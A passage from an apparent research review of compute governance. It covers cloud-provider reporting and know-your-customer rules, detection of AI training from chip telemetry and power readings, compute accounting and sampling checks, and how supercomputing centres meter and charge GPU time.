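4. It asks customers on those configurations to declare what they are running, compares the declarations with the readings, and follows up where the classifier is unsure.

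Training is harder to detect when the customer tries to hide it. Disguising a run usually makes it less efficient, and Heim and colleagues suggest that on a run costing tens of millions of dollars the loss could deter many attempts. But in April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test of how well classification holds up against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, over five rounds of adversarial iteration, using only chip readings that do not expose the model or its training data. One workshop paper can hardly settle the question for clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Providers would also need to repeat this kind of test, because even the signature of ordinary training changes as models and hardware do.

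Another signal Ansari cites, from the RAND report *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance* (Moon and colleagues, 2025), is the share of a chip's instructions that are combined multiply-and-add operations. A high share suggests that the chip is running AI rather than, say, graphics. The signal is probably less useful for telling training from inference, because both consist mostly of these operations.

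Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. The model generates answers during such a run, which looks like inference from outside, but the European Commission's rules seem to count it as training compute. A classifier that correctly labels every hour by its activity could therefore miss a large part of the compute that counts under the rules.

### Four roles for cloud companies

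Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. The companies would act as securers, protecting models and training data from theft; record keepers, storing data on who used how much compute; verifiers, checking what customers declare; and enforcers, limiting or refusing access to customers that break the rules.

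Providers would mostly keep the records they already keep. Their security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. Heim and colleagues rate compute accounting as feasible and classification as "likely feasible" for large pre-training and inference jobs. They consider it impossible for now to check which data a customer trained on, or to block a particular model, without looking at the customer's content. Providers can easily cut off a whole account, and they already do so.

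If a customer with enough chips for a reportable run declares that it is training several small models instead, the provider could compare this with the readings, ask for an explanation if they don't match, and refer the case to the regulator if the answer is unconvincing. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would keep most customers' data away from the government.

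Before renting a developer enough chips to cross a threshold, a provider could require proof that the developer has notified the government. For developers that rent chips, this would allow enforcement to begin before the training run and close the gap left by the EU's two-week deadline.

### Identifying the customer

The records are of little use if nobody knows who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. The requirement would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would review regularly with industry. Providers would also keep records, look for fraud and report customers that match a high-risk profile. The government would need agreements with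 other countries and staff to run the scheme.

Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, because providers already bill by chip-hours and can convert these to operations. As Ansari describes the scheme, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. The conversion depends on how fast the provider assumes the chips run. If the provider sets a warning at half of 10^26 FLOP and assumes peak speed, the customer renting 20,000 H100s for 60 days would trigger it after about 29 days. If the provider assumes 40% utilisation, the warning would come after 73 days, when the rental has already ended. Peak speed is the safer assumption for a warning, even though it overstates how much compute the customer has used.

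A determined customer can supply false names and payment details. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend the deeper checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which trace the people who ultimately own or control a company. These checks are expensive, but few customers rent enough chips to need them. According to Ansari, the RAND report adds that identity checks depend less on compute thresholds than on access to specialised information about the user's identity and intentions.

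Identifying customers is also useful for export controls, because a provider can stop a rental at any time, while a government can't recall a chip once it has left the country. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that standard billing already lets providers monitor and control each customer's use. Egan and Heim therefore oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They expect it would reduce US cloud companies' market share and push China to build its own capacity.

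The United States had no general duty of this kind when Egan and Heim wrote, and *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) still calls the lack of oversight "a glaring gap". Its main example is Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. According to the article, the case became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Amazon's records presumably showed which chips the university used and for how long, but nobody discovered the case through them.

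### Use spread over several providers

A customer that divides its work among several accounts or providers could stay below a threshold at each of them. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a bank transfer into smaller ones to avoid a reporting limit. The problem is fairly easy to solve within one provider, which can see all its own data centres, but when the work is spread across providers, someone has to combine their records.

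Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method that sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between nodes. The method classifies a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three measures, as potential training if it exceeds only one or two, and as something else if it exceeds none. The limit on a single job's total operations is set low, for instance at a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that the method also catches jobs that are parts of a larger run.

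The method then adds up one customer's possible training jobs across all providers and time periods, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined computation or speed is over a limit, an inspector takes a closer look. Seferis and Fist argue that adding misleading activity can't bring a job under the limits, because the customer can't remove the computation that training needs.

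This argument rests on stated assumptions rather than an experiment, and one of its two writers also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all of them verify identities, and that they share reports with each other or with a central body. Such sharing is only partly in place today. The identity checks are also essential because the method adds up jobs per customer and would miss a link between two accounts in unrelated names.

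False alarms could be a bigger problem than Seferis and Fist expect. They want the limit on speed to be so low that a customer below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the frontier would have moved on. If a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP, a three-year minimum puts the limit at the output of fewer than 3,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Seferis and Fist consider unnecessary inspections affordable because few companies can pay for frontier training, but a much larger group probably uses that many H100s, including many companies that will never train a frontier model.

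Heim and colleagues also reply that if a threshold is just above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each. This argument is much weaker for a model that only slightly exceeds the threshold, and for a threshold that many models have already passed, such as the EU's.

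### Training in distant locations

Chips in a training run normally exchange results at every step, which requires fast links, but newer methods let distant sites exchange results less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of performance, but these experiments used only four servers with eight H100s each and models of up to 1 billion parameters.

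Even so, the remaining traffic would be large for a frontier model. The parameters of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Llama's training took roughly a million steps, so exchanging the parameters every 500 steps would mean about 2,000 exchanges, with each site sending some 1.6 petabytes in total. A provider that meters outgoing data would record this traffic, and Seferis and Fist expect its regular timing to be recognisable too. Whether it would stand out depends on what else the customer sends, since some ordinary businesses also move petabytes.

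Seferis and Fist identify one kind of training for which their method fails, in which the parts need almost no communication until the end. They know of only small-scale examples, but think regulators might need proof from the chips themselves if such training worked at the frontier. Ansari is less optimistic about distributed training in general and notes that classification becomes less accurate when a run is divided among providers.

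### Owned clusters and foreign clouds

A developer that owns its cluster has no outside provider to check its figures. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem in close partnerships, such as those between OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon, because the provider profits from the developer's success and so has a reason to overlook a false report. They suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections, a register of chip sales and perhaps licences for providers. Independent sensors are another option. Much of the most advanced research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies, so oversight through providers is weakest for the most capable models.

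A government can't easily require records from a cloud provider outside its jurisdiction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese companies can legally rent compute from US clouds and from clouds in third countries. A strict national rule might also drive customers to places with looser ones. Heim and colleagues propose a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places that adequately oversee their cloud companies. This would work only while the members lead in chip production, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could hurt the US chip industry.

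### Records and content

Customers have commercial reasons to object even to modest reporting. The size and timing of a training run can reveal a company's plans to competitors, and detailed chip readings might expose information about the customer's data. Sharing records between providers also raises antitrust questions, on which Egan and Heim recommend official guidance. Foreign customers who fear that a government will use the reports for espionage may choose a provider from another country. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments instead of the US government.

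The objections are much stronger when a rule requires access to content. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data, and how Amazon and Microsoft let them keep the keys to themselves. The companies also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates data during processing so the operator can't read it. A provider in this position can't hand over readable content unless someone changes the system.

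Lu argues that forcing such a change could violate the US Constitution in two ways. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and Lu contends that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy even on another company's computers. The First Amendment protects speech, and Lu treats computer code as speech, so an order to write decryption tools would compel a company to speak against its own promises to customers. But Lu considers it constitutional to require reports of objective measures, such as the processing power used or the length of training.

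In Lu's view, the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule crossed that line because it asked providers to report models based on what they might be able to do. Lu is arguing for what courts should decide, not reporting a ruling. The argument about compelled speech seems the more ambitious half because it depends on treating a technical mechanism as expression. The argument also doesn't apply in other countries, which have different privacy laws.

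A cloud provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even if encryption keeps the customer's model and data completely secret. A law that requires only these records can therefore avoid most of the constitutional difficulty, but the records give an upper bound on the compute used to train a particular model rather than the total.

Confidential computing might eventually narrow that gap. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use protected hardware to prove a single fact, such as how much compute a training run used or the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary protected environment. However, Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these proofs in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished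 models.

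## Can power and other physical measurements check a reported figure?

A developer that owns its cluster controls nearly every record of what the chips did. It would have less control over a power meter that an inspector has clamped to the supply cable and sealed, because the meter doesn't depend on the developer's chips or software. Several studies from 2026 examine what an inspector could learn from such measurements. They rely on simulations or experiments with one or two chips, so it is uncertain how well their results would hold for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

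An inspector can probably tell fairly reliably from power readings whether a facility is training a model, but the readings are a poor guide to how much computation a training run used if the operator wants to hide the amount.

### Why training shows up in the power supply

The chips in a large training run work in lockstep, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second. Calculation takes 55 to 80% of the cycle, and power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange.

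A chatbot service's power consumption has no such common rhythm, because users send requests at irregular times and the software keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones. The training rhythm is very faint on a single chip, because it doesn't have to wait for other chips. On one Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a fluctuation of only about 0.4% of the board's power.

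An inspector can infer from the rhythm of the power draw that many chips are working in lockstep, but not how many operations they perform in each cycle. Estimating that number requires converting energy into operations, and the energy per operation varies with the workload.

### Detecting training from a facility's power

Operators treat power readings from whole data centres as proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. In their simulated facility, one main job accounted for 90% of the computing load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either a training run or a service answering users' requests. The researchers generated 200 five-minute power recordings for each type of main job and tried to tell the two types apart.

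As a baseline, Kimpson and colleagues used a test for a rhythm at one fixed frequency. It detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% when it drifted slightly and 23% when it drifted more. The rhythm of real training runs drifts because an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow every step for minutes or hours. They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of drift they tried, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

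The method works with a simple meter that takes two readings a second, provided each reading averages over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. The hourly or monthly totals on an electricity bill are therefore useless for this purpose, even if they are perfectly accurate.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per recording is still too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest facility would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from many periods, which lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day of monitoring.

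They also tested eight ways of disguising a run, most of which hid almost nothing. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In a small experiment, training with this disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

Computing work other than training can look like training. The researchers tested their three classifiers on five loads that do not train a model, including a service that receives requests at regular intervals and a circuit that manages a chip's power. All three classifiers labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, but is weak evidence of a violation by itself. The method would also react to small training jobs that the rules allow, unless the inspector had accounted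 for them when setting the alarm level.

The detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part is based on a published model that other researchers developed to study the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a real service. A real service with a more regular load could cause many more false alarms.

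The largest models may also have a slower rhythm than the one simulated. The method searches for cycles lasting between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. At Llama 3.1 405B's full batch size, one step took about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16,384 GPUs, each running at 400 trillion FLOP/s, complete in about six seconds. This search would therefore have missed Llama's main rhythm, although shorter exchanges within each step might still have been visible. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector can search for slower rhythms by analysing longer stretches of the recording. An inspector would also have to place the meter carefully, because some data centres may install energy storage that smooths out power swings to protect the grid.

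### Checking declared work on one GPU

Most attempts to recognise training teach a classifier with labelled examples of training and other work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew while it ran 17 models. Their classifier identified training with 97% accuracy on families of models it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which uses the chips' own readings, reached 98%. But one way of disguising training cut detection to between 48 and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, until they added a second test that restored it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43% against the hardest disguise.

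In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) takes the opposite approach. The operator declares a workload, and the inspector records the chip's supply current while the chip runs it. Later, the inspector's monitor raises an alarm whenever the current differs from that recording. This method needs no examples of forbidden work, and hidden training can escape notice only if it resembles the specific workload declared.

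The experiment used one H200 chip with a current probe around its supply cable. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, ran it for users, did other work or sat idle. The declared work was processing prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds.

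The baseline, a classifier trained on labelled examples, also caught all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms in just under half an hour of declared reply generation, while Kimpson's monitor raised none. Half an hour is too short to establish a reliable false-alarm rate, and the monitor's true rate could be as high as about six an hour. The monitor raised one false alarm over all 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time.

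One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip. But at that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips separately would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would need to combine readings from many chips or look only for alarms that persist across large groups. Kimpson did not test either option, or one probe shared by several chips.

The approach depends heavily on the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That failure is easy to notice, but if the reference contains training, the monitor can later miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they run themselves, using examples that closely resemble the declared work.

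The reference also has to cover normal variation. A reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. A commercial service that runs many models under changing demand would need a much larger reference, and Kimpson did not measure how the effort grows. Some evidence suggests that recordings transfer between similar models. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a check based only on power readings from training Llama models also recognised training of the Qwen model family as similar. The check clearly separated inference from training, but BERT-base, an older language model, was close to the boundary.

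Kimpson's model has 168 million parameters, so Llama 3.1 405B is about 2,400 times larger. The experiment also involved no communication between chips, which is a central part of frontier training. The results are good evidence that the current reveals what one chip is doing, but they provide little evidence about how well inspectors could monitor a cluster.

### Estimating the amount of computation

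Another 2026 experiment estimated how many FLOP a training run used from its power consumption. The experimenter used a workstation with two V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and ran 88 different configurations of a small language-model training job ten times each. Software counted the actual FLOP for comparison. The basic estimate followed the energy:

**FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP**

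The experimenter fitted the formula's energy values to two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1%. Using power alone, without the readings for memory activity and traffic between the chips, reduced it to 12.9%. A small neural network reduced it further, to 10.4%.

An honest estimate based on a model's size differs from one based on its chip-hours by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a third estimate with a median error of 10% could help a regulator decide between them. When the experimenter disguised the workload, the median error rose to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate estimator for undisguised jobs but also the easiest to mislead.

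The setup was very far from a frontier cluster, since Llama's run used about 8,000 times as many chips, and much newer ones. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a dishonest operator might be able to alter, so an inspector would need to repeat the experiment with external meters. The same person designed the estimator and the disguises, and independent attackers might well find better disguises.

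*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much computation a power reading can rule out when the operator is uncooperative. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, where the chip stores the data and even which values it multiplies. A power meter shows none of these factors, so the same reading is consistent with many different amounts of computation.

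Suppose an operator declares 10^25 operations, and the inspector knows only that each one takes between 1.5 and 2 trillionths of a joule. The declared work could then have used anywhere from 15 to 20 trillion joules. If the meter shows 20 trillion, the inspector can't tell whether the declared work was expensive or whether it used 15 trillion and something else used the remaining 5 trillion. At 1.5 trillionths of a joule each, that remainder is enough for about 3.3 × 10^24 further operations. In general:

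**Hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

Hidden work must also fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free, so the limit is the smaller of the two amounts. Kimpson and colleagues express this limit as a fraction of what the machine could do at peak speed in the number format the operator declares. From measurements on A100s, they calculate a worst case of 1.16, which is above 1 because chips run faster in some other formats. In that case, a power reading alone may rule out almost nothing. A real machine might not meet all the worst-case assumptions at once, but a schedule they constructed still hid at least 0.41 of the same peak.

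The limit is much tighter when the inspector knows more about the declared work. In the most restricted case, where the inspector can re-run that work under the same operating conditions, the fraction falls to 0.059.

The 10% error on the V100s and the worst case of 1.16 on the A100s measure different things. The V100 error applies to jobs that resemble those used to calibrate the estimator, so it is relevant to a regulator checking a generally honest company for mistakes. The A100 figure covers anything an operator could conceivably have done with the same energy, so it matters more for an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

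### Subtracting what has an explanation

An inspector can also check how much of a cluster's total capacity is unaccounted for. In residual accounting, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector verifies as many entries as possible, and both calculate how much capacity remains unexplained. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the inspector does not need to know exactly how it was used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this approach "compute accounting".

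Consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s that runs for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the inspector can explain this total only to within 10%, about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP remain unexplained, which is three times the EU threshold for models with systemic risk. This equals 21.6 million GPU-hours, or 70% of the time Meta lists for training Llama 3.1 405B. A 10% error is well within the 30% the European Commission allows for a single model's estimate, but on a cluster of this size it could conceal the training of an entire large model.

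The same percentage error leaves more computation unexplained as clusters grow, while a legal threshold stays where it is:

| H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation | Total FLOP | Unexplained at 10% error | Error that leaves exactly 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.33% |

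A higher threshold is easier to check. An error of up to about 33% would be small enough to check California's threshold of 10^26 operations on the cluster of 100,000 chips.

Power readings alone can't give 3.3% accuracy against an uncooperative operator. The cluster's peak capacity over the 90 days is 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the best result for the A100s, 0.059, also applied to H100s, up to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP could remain hidden. Even with re-running, that would be enough to train a model more than four times over the EU threshold.

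Errors in the estimates for individual jobs may partly cancel out. If the cluster ran 100 jobs of equal size and the inspector's estimate for each was off by 10% in a random direction, the total would be off by about 1%. But a 10% error that affects all jobs in the same way, such as one from a wrong assumption about the energy per operation, would leave the total off by 10%. An operator trying to hide something would also prefer errors that all go in the same direction.

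The calculation assumes 40% utilisation for the unexplained hours as well. To get an upper limit, the inspector has to assume the chips ran at peak speed during those hours, which raises the unexplained amount from 3.1 to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector can lower this figure by showing that some of the chips were idle. Power meters are probably more useful for this than for counting operations, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

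### Counting the chips

Residual accounting only works if the inspector knows about all the chips. At 40% utilisation, 3,250 H100s can perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in 90 days. If an operator declares 100,000 chips and has another 3,250 elsewhere, the inspector could account for every hour of the declared cluster's use and still miss a model at the threshold. Over a full year, about 800 undeclared chips would be enough.

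Scher and Thiergart would build the inventory by tracking chips and their supply chain, because secret data centres may be hard to find and new training methods could let several small sites work together. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes the supply chain easier to watch. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

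A less intrusive method would check each chip's location by timing its responses to servers in known places and estimating its distance from them. The chip would identify itself with a secret cryptographic key. Scher and Thiergart think current chips need better protection first, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

An inventory can leave out chips that could not take part in a large run. For example, an operator could connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group can still answer users' requests, which involve little data, but it can't efficiently exchange results with other groups during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising ideas, but warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips if distributed training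 improves.

Erben and colleagues propose a simpler inventory for enforcing the AI Act. Their other methods, such as comparing several estimates, mainly check the figures for models that a developer has declared. To find undeclared models, they would identify the largest cloud customers and keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Regulators could start with public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and then require companies to disclose their clusters and chip sellers to disclose large sales. The AI Office could use the map to decide which companies to question. The map would probably miss a few thousand chips, so it wouldn't be complete enough for residual accounting between rival states.

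### Re-running samples of declared work

Cankaya expects that, under an agreement between governments that distrust each other, inspectors would have to check individual jobs as well as totals such as a model's training FLOP or the shares of training and inference. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that operators could add to existing data centres.

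An inspector can check the jobs an operator declares by repeating a random sample of them. The operator keeps the code, data and intermediate results of each job, and the inspector later chooses a few short stretches and runs them again. If the results match, the operator did that work. If the repeated stretch also takes as long as the operator declared, there was little time left for anything else.

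Sampling needs little computation. On the cluster of 100,000 chips, false entries would have to make up about 3.3% of the register to hide 10^25 FLOP. If the inspector divides the register into equal parts and a share *f* of them is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false part is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 3.3%, about 90 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If each part covers 1,000 GPU-hours, the checks take about 90,000 of the cluster's 216 million GPU-hours, or 0.04%. This assumes that every check of a false entry exposes it, which may be optimistic.

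The main obstacle is confidentiality. The inspector needs the developer's code and data to repeat the work, and the developer won't want a rival government to see them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, but no such facility exists yet, and they say it would be hard to achieve.

The inspector also has to know that the operator hasn't since changed the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable that enters or leaves the cluster to calculate a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the data that pass through. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a fingerprint and have a protected facility check them. If the operator supplied different data, the fingerprint would not match. The design is for future agreements and is meant to prevent anyone from secretly taking the results of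 undeclared work out of the cluster.

### Meters on the chip

A secure meter on each chip would avoid much of the uncertainty of measuring power from outside, because it could record the chip's activity directly. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate processor next to an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would destroy the AI chip.

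In 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. That estimate now looks optimistic, because Kimpson and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that relying on a chip's own readings would require tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy monitoring software, neither of which existed yet. Fitting such a device to every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would also be a large project, and developers would worry about faults and what the device might reveal.

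### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof could show that a computation took place, without revealing the model or requiring a trusted data centre. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several academic and industry partners, does this for inference. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, it proves that a specific model generated a specific reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

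The operator first spends about 39 minutes creating a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters, which covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computation per GPU as generating the replies normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load the team tested.

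At that cost, no company could prove all its replies, but an inspector could ask for proofs of a random sample, as with re-running. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the cost of inference. Help Net Security reports that the team has formally proved the protocol secure but doesn't promise that the published code matches it exactly, so FlashProve is not ready for enforcement.

In residual accounting, FlashProve could confirm that a company's chips produced the replies it declared, and an inspector could then subtract the computation those replies required. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a billion tokens from Llama 4 Maverick account for only about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a company would need to have generated about 300 trillion such tokens to explain 10^25 FLOP. FlashProve doesn't prove anything about training, so the inspector would still need other evidence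 to account for the hours the chips spent on training, experiments and failed jobs.

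## How do shared computing centres ration by meter, and how do users respond?

Research supercomputing centres own their machines and run the schedulers, so they can measure how much computing each user uses without sealed meters or cryptographic proofs. They also use these measurements to ration computing time. Apertus 1.5, for example, was allocated 9 million GPU-hours. Some companies have recently started to count their employees' use of AI too. Both settings provide direct evidence of how people behave when someone meters their computing.

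### Awards, charges and balances

A research group applies for computing time, and the centre awards it a budget for a fixed period. The budget may be in node-hours or in service units, a centre's own currency for time on different machines. When a job ends, the accounting software works out a charge from the scheduler's record and subtracts it from the group's balance. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's main centre for open research, uses this formula:

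**Charge = hours × nodes × priority factor × machine factor**

The priority factor lets users start jobs sooner in exchange for a higher charge. On Derecho, a supercomputer at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), the factor is 0.7 for economy jobs, 1.0 for regular jobs and 1.5 for premium jobs. The same job is therefore charged more than twice as much at premium priority as at economy.

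If a project's balance becomes negative, NERSC emails its leaders, who can ask for more time. Once the project receives more time, restricted users regain access within two hours, according to NERSC's *Managing Your Allocation and Your Users*.

Slurm, the scheduler that Alps uses, can charge for several resources at once. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, part of the documentation from the company that develops Slurm, gives an example with 1 unit for each processor core, 0.25 for each gigabyte of memory and 2 for each GPU. At those rates, a job on one node with 16 cores, 128 gigabytes and four GPUs costs:

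(16 × 1) + (128 × 0.25) + (4 × 2) = 56 units per hour

If the job runs for ten hours, the charge is 560 units, and a project that started with 10,000 has 9,440 left. The centre can also set Slurm to charge only for the resource with the highest charge on each node. Here that is memory, so the job would use 320 units and the GPUs would add nothing. If the centre sets no weights, Slurm counts only processor cores, and the charge is 160 units.

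Slurm can use the total to block jobs that exceed a limit, or to lower the priority of heavy users. The second method, called fair share, normally lets past use fade. With a half-life of one week, the 560 units would count as 280 a week later. Better HPC, which documents a program for managing allocations, tells centres with fixed budgets to switch this fading off, because otherwise time that a project has already used would reappear in its accounts.

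### An idle chip costs as much as a busy one

Slurm's formula counts the resources the scheduler assigns to a job, so the job in the example is charged 560 units even if its four GPUs do nothing for ten hours. NCAR charges users of Derecho's main queue for whole nodes, according to *Managing your allocation*. Someone who requests 18 cores on each of two nodes is charged for all 256 cores, about seven times as many as the job can use. Centres charge this way because nobody else can use reserved hardware, as Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues explain in *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025).

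Service units are also a poor guide to how much computation a project could have done. NLR, a US national laboratory, charges 10 units for an hour on an ordinary node of its Kestrel supercomputer and 100 for an hour on a GPU node. The GPU node's theoretical peak speed is almost 30 times higher, so each unit used there provides about three times as much peak computation. Converting a project's units into even a rough number of FLOP would require knowing how it divided its time between the two types of node.

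### Can a centre charge for work delivered?

A centre that charged only for the energy a job used would remove most of the cost of holding an idle chip. Kamatar and colleagues propose a compromise:

**Energy charge = (energy used + energy the hardware would use at full rated power) ÷ 2**

Suppose a user holds a node rated at 1 kilowatt for ten hours. A busy job that uses 9 kilowatt-hours is charged 9.5, and an idle one that uses 2 is charged 6. Using less energy lowers the charge, but the user is still charged for keeping others off the node.

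A centre's pricing can encourage users to choose slower hardware that uses more energy. In one of Kamatar and colleagues' tests, a large matrix calculation took 2,321 seconds and 889 kilojoules on a single P100, an older Nvidia GPU, but 1,396 seconds and 635 kilojoules on two. A centre that charged by peak speed and time would charge less for the run on the single P100.

Li and colleagues want to charge for what hardware can deliver at a given moment. In October 2026, they described a unit for this purpose, the D-PIN standard compute unit. Each chip first gets a rating based on its specifications, relative to an H100:

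**Rating = 0.35 × speed + 0.20 × memory size + 0.25 × memory speed + 0.15 × link speed + 0.05 × energy efficiency**

An H100 therefore scores 1. The system then adjusts the rating for delays in communication between chips, overheating, faults and existing load. A server with eight directly linked H100s has a communication factor of 0.95, so it counts as 7.6 units. If overheating slowed it by 10%, it would count as 6.84.

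Li and colleagues' validation uses ten servers in Shanghai with a combined rating of 59.5 units. They report that the system billed about 33,000 unit-hours in the first month, and note that this agrees with 59.5 units × 720 hours × 78% average GPU activity. But they calculate the bill from those same three numbers and have no separate measurement of what the servers delivered. They also check that the bill is below the servers' maximum of about 42,800 unit-hours, but any activity level below 100% would pass that check.

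The ratings are also uncertain. Li and colleagues give AMD's MI300X chip a rating of 0.89 based on their own tests, while the formula gives 1.55. They regard the gap as evidence that specifications are a poor measure of deliverable compute. It could also mean that the weights, which are still initial guesses, are wrong. Outsiders can't settle the question without the internal test records. Three of the ten servers, with a third of the total capacity, have ratings that aren't based on such tests. Li and colleagues also describe the power figure of 54.5 kilowatts as measured, but it is an estimate from the chips' rated power.

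The paper is also unclear about how idle time is charged. In one place it bases the charge on the capacity a user occupies, and in another on capacity multiplied by measured activity. The first rule charges users in full for an idle chip, while the second charges them nothing. Which rule applies probably affects users' behaviour more than the accuracy of the ratings does.

### Telling users what they consume

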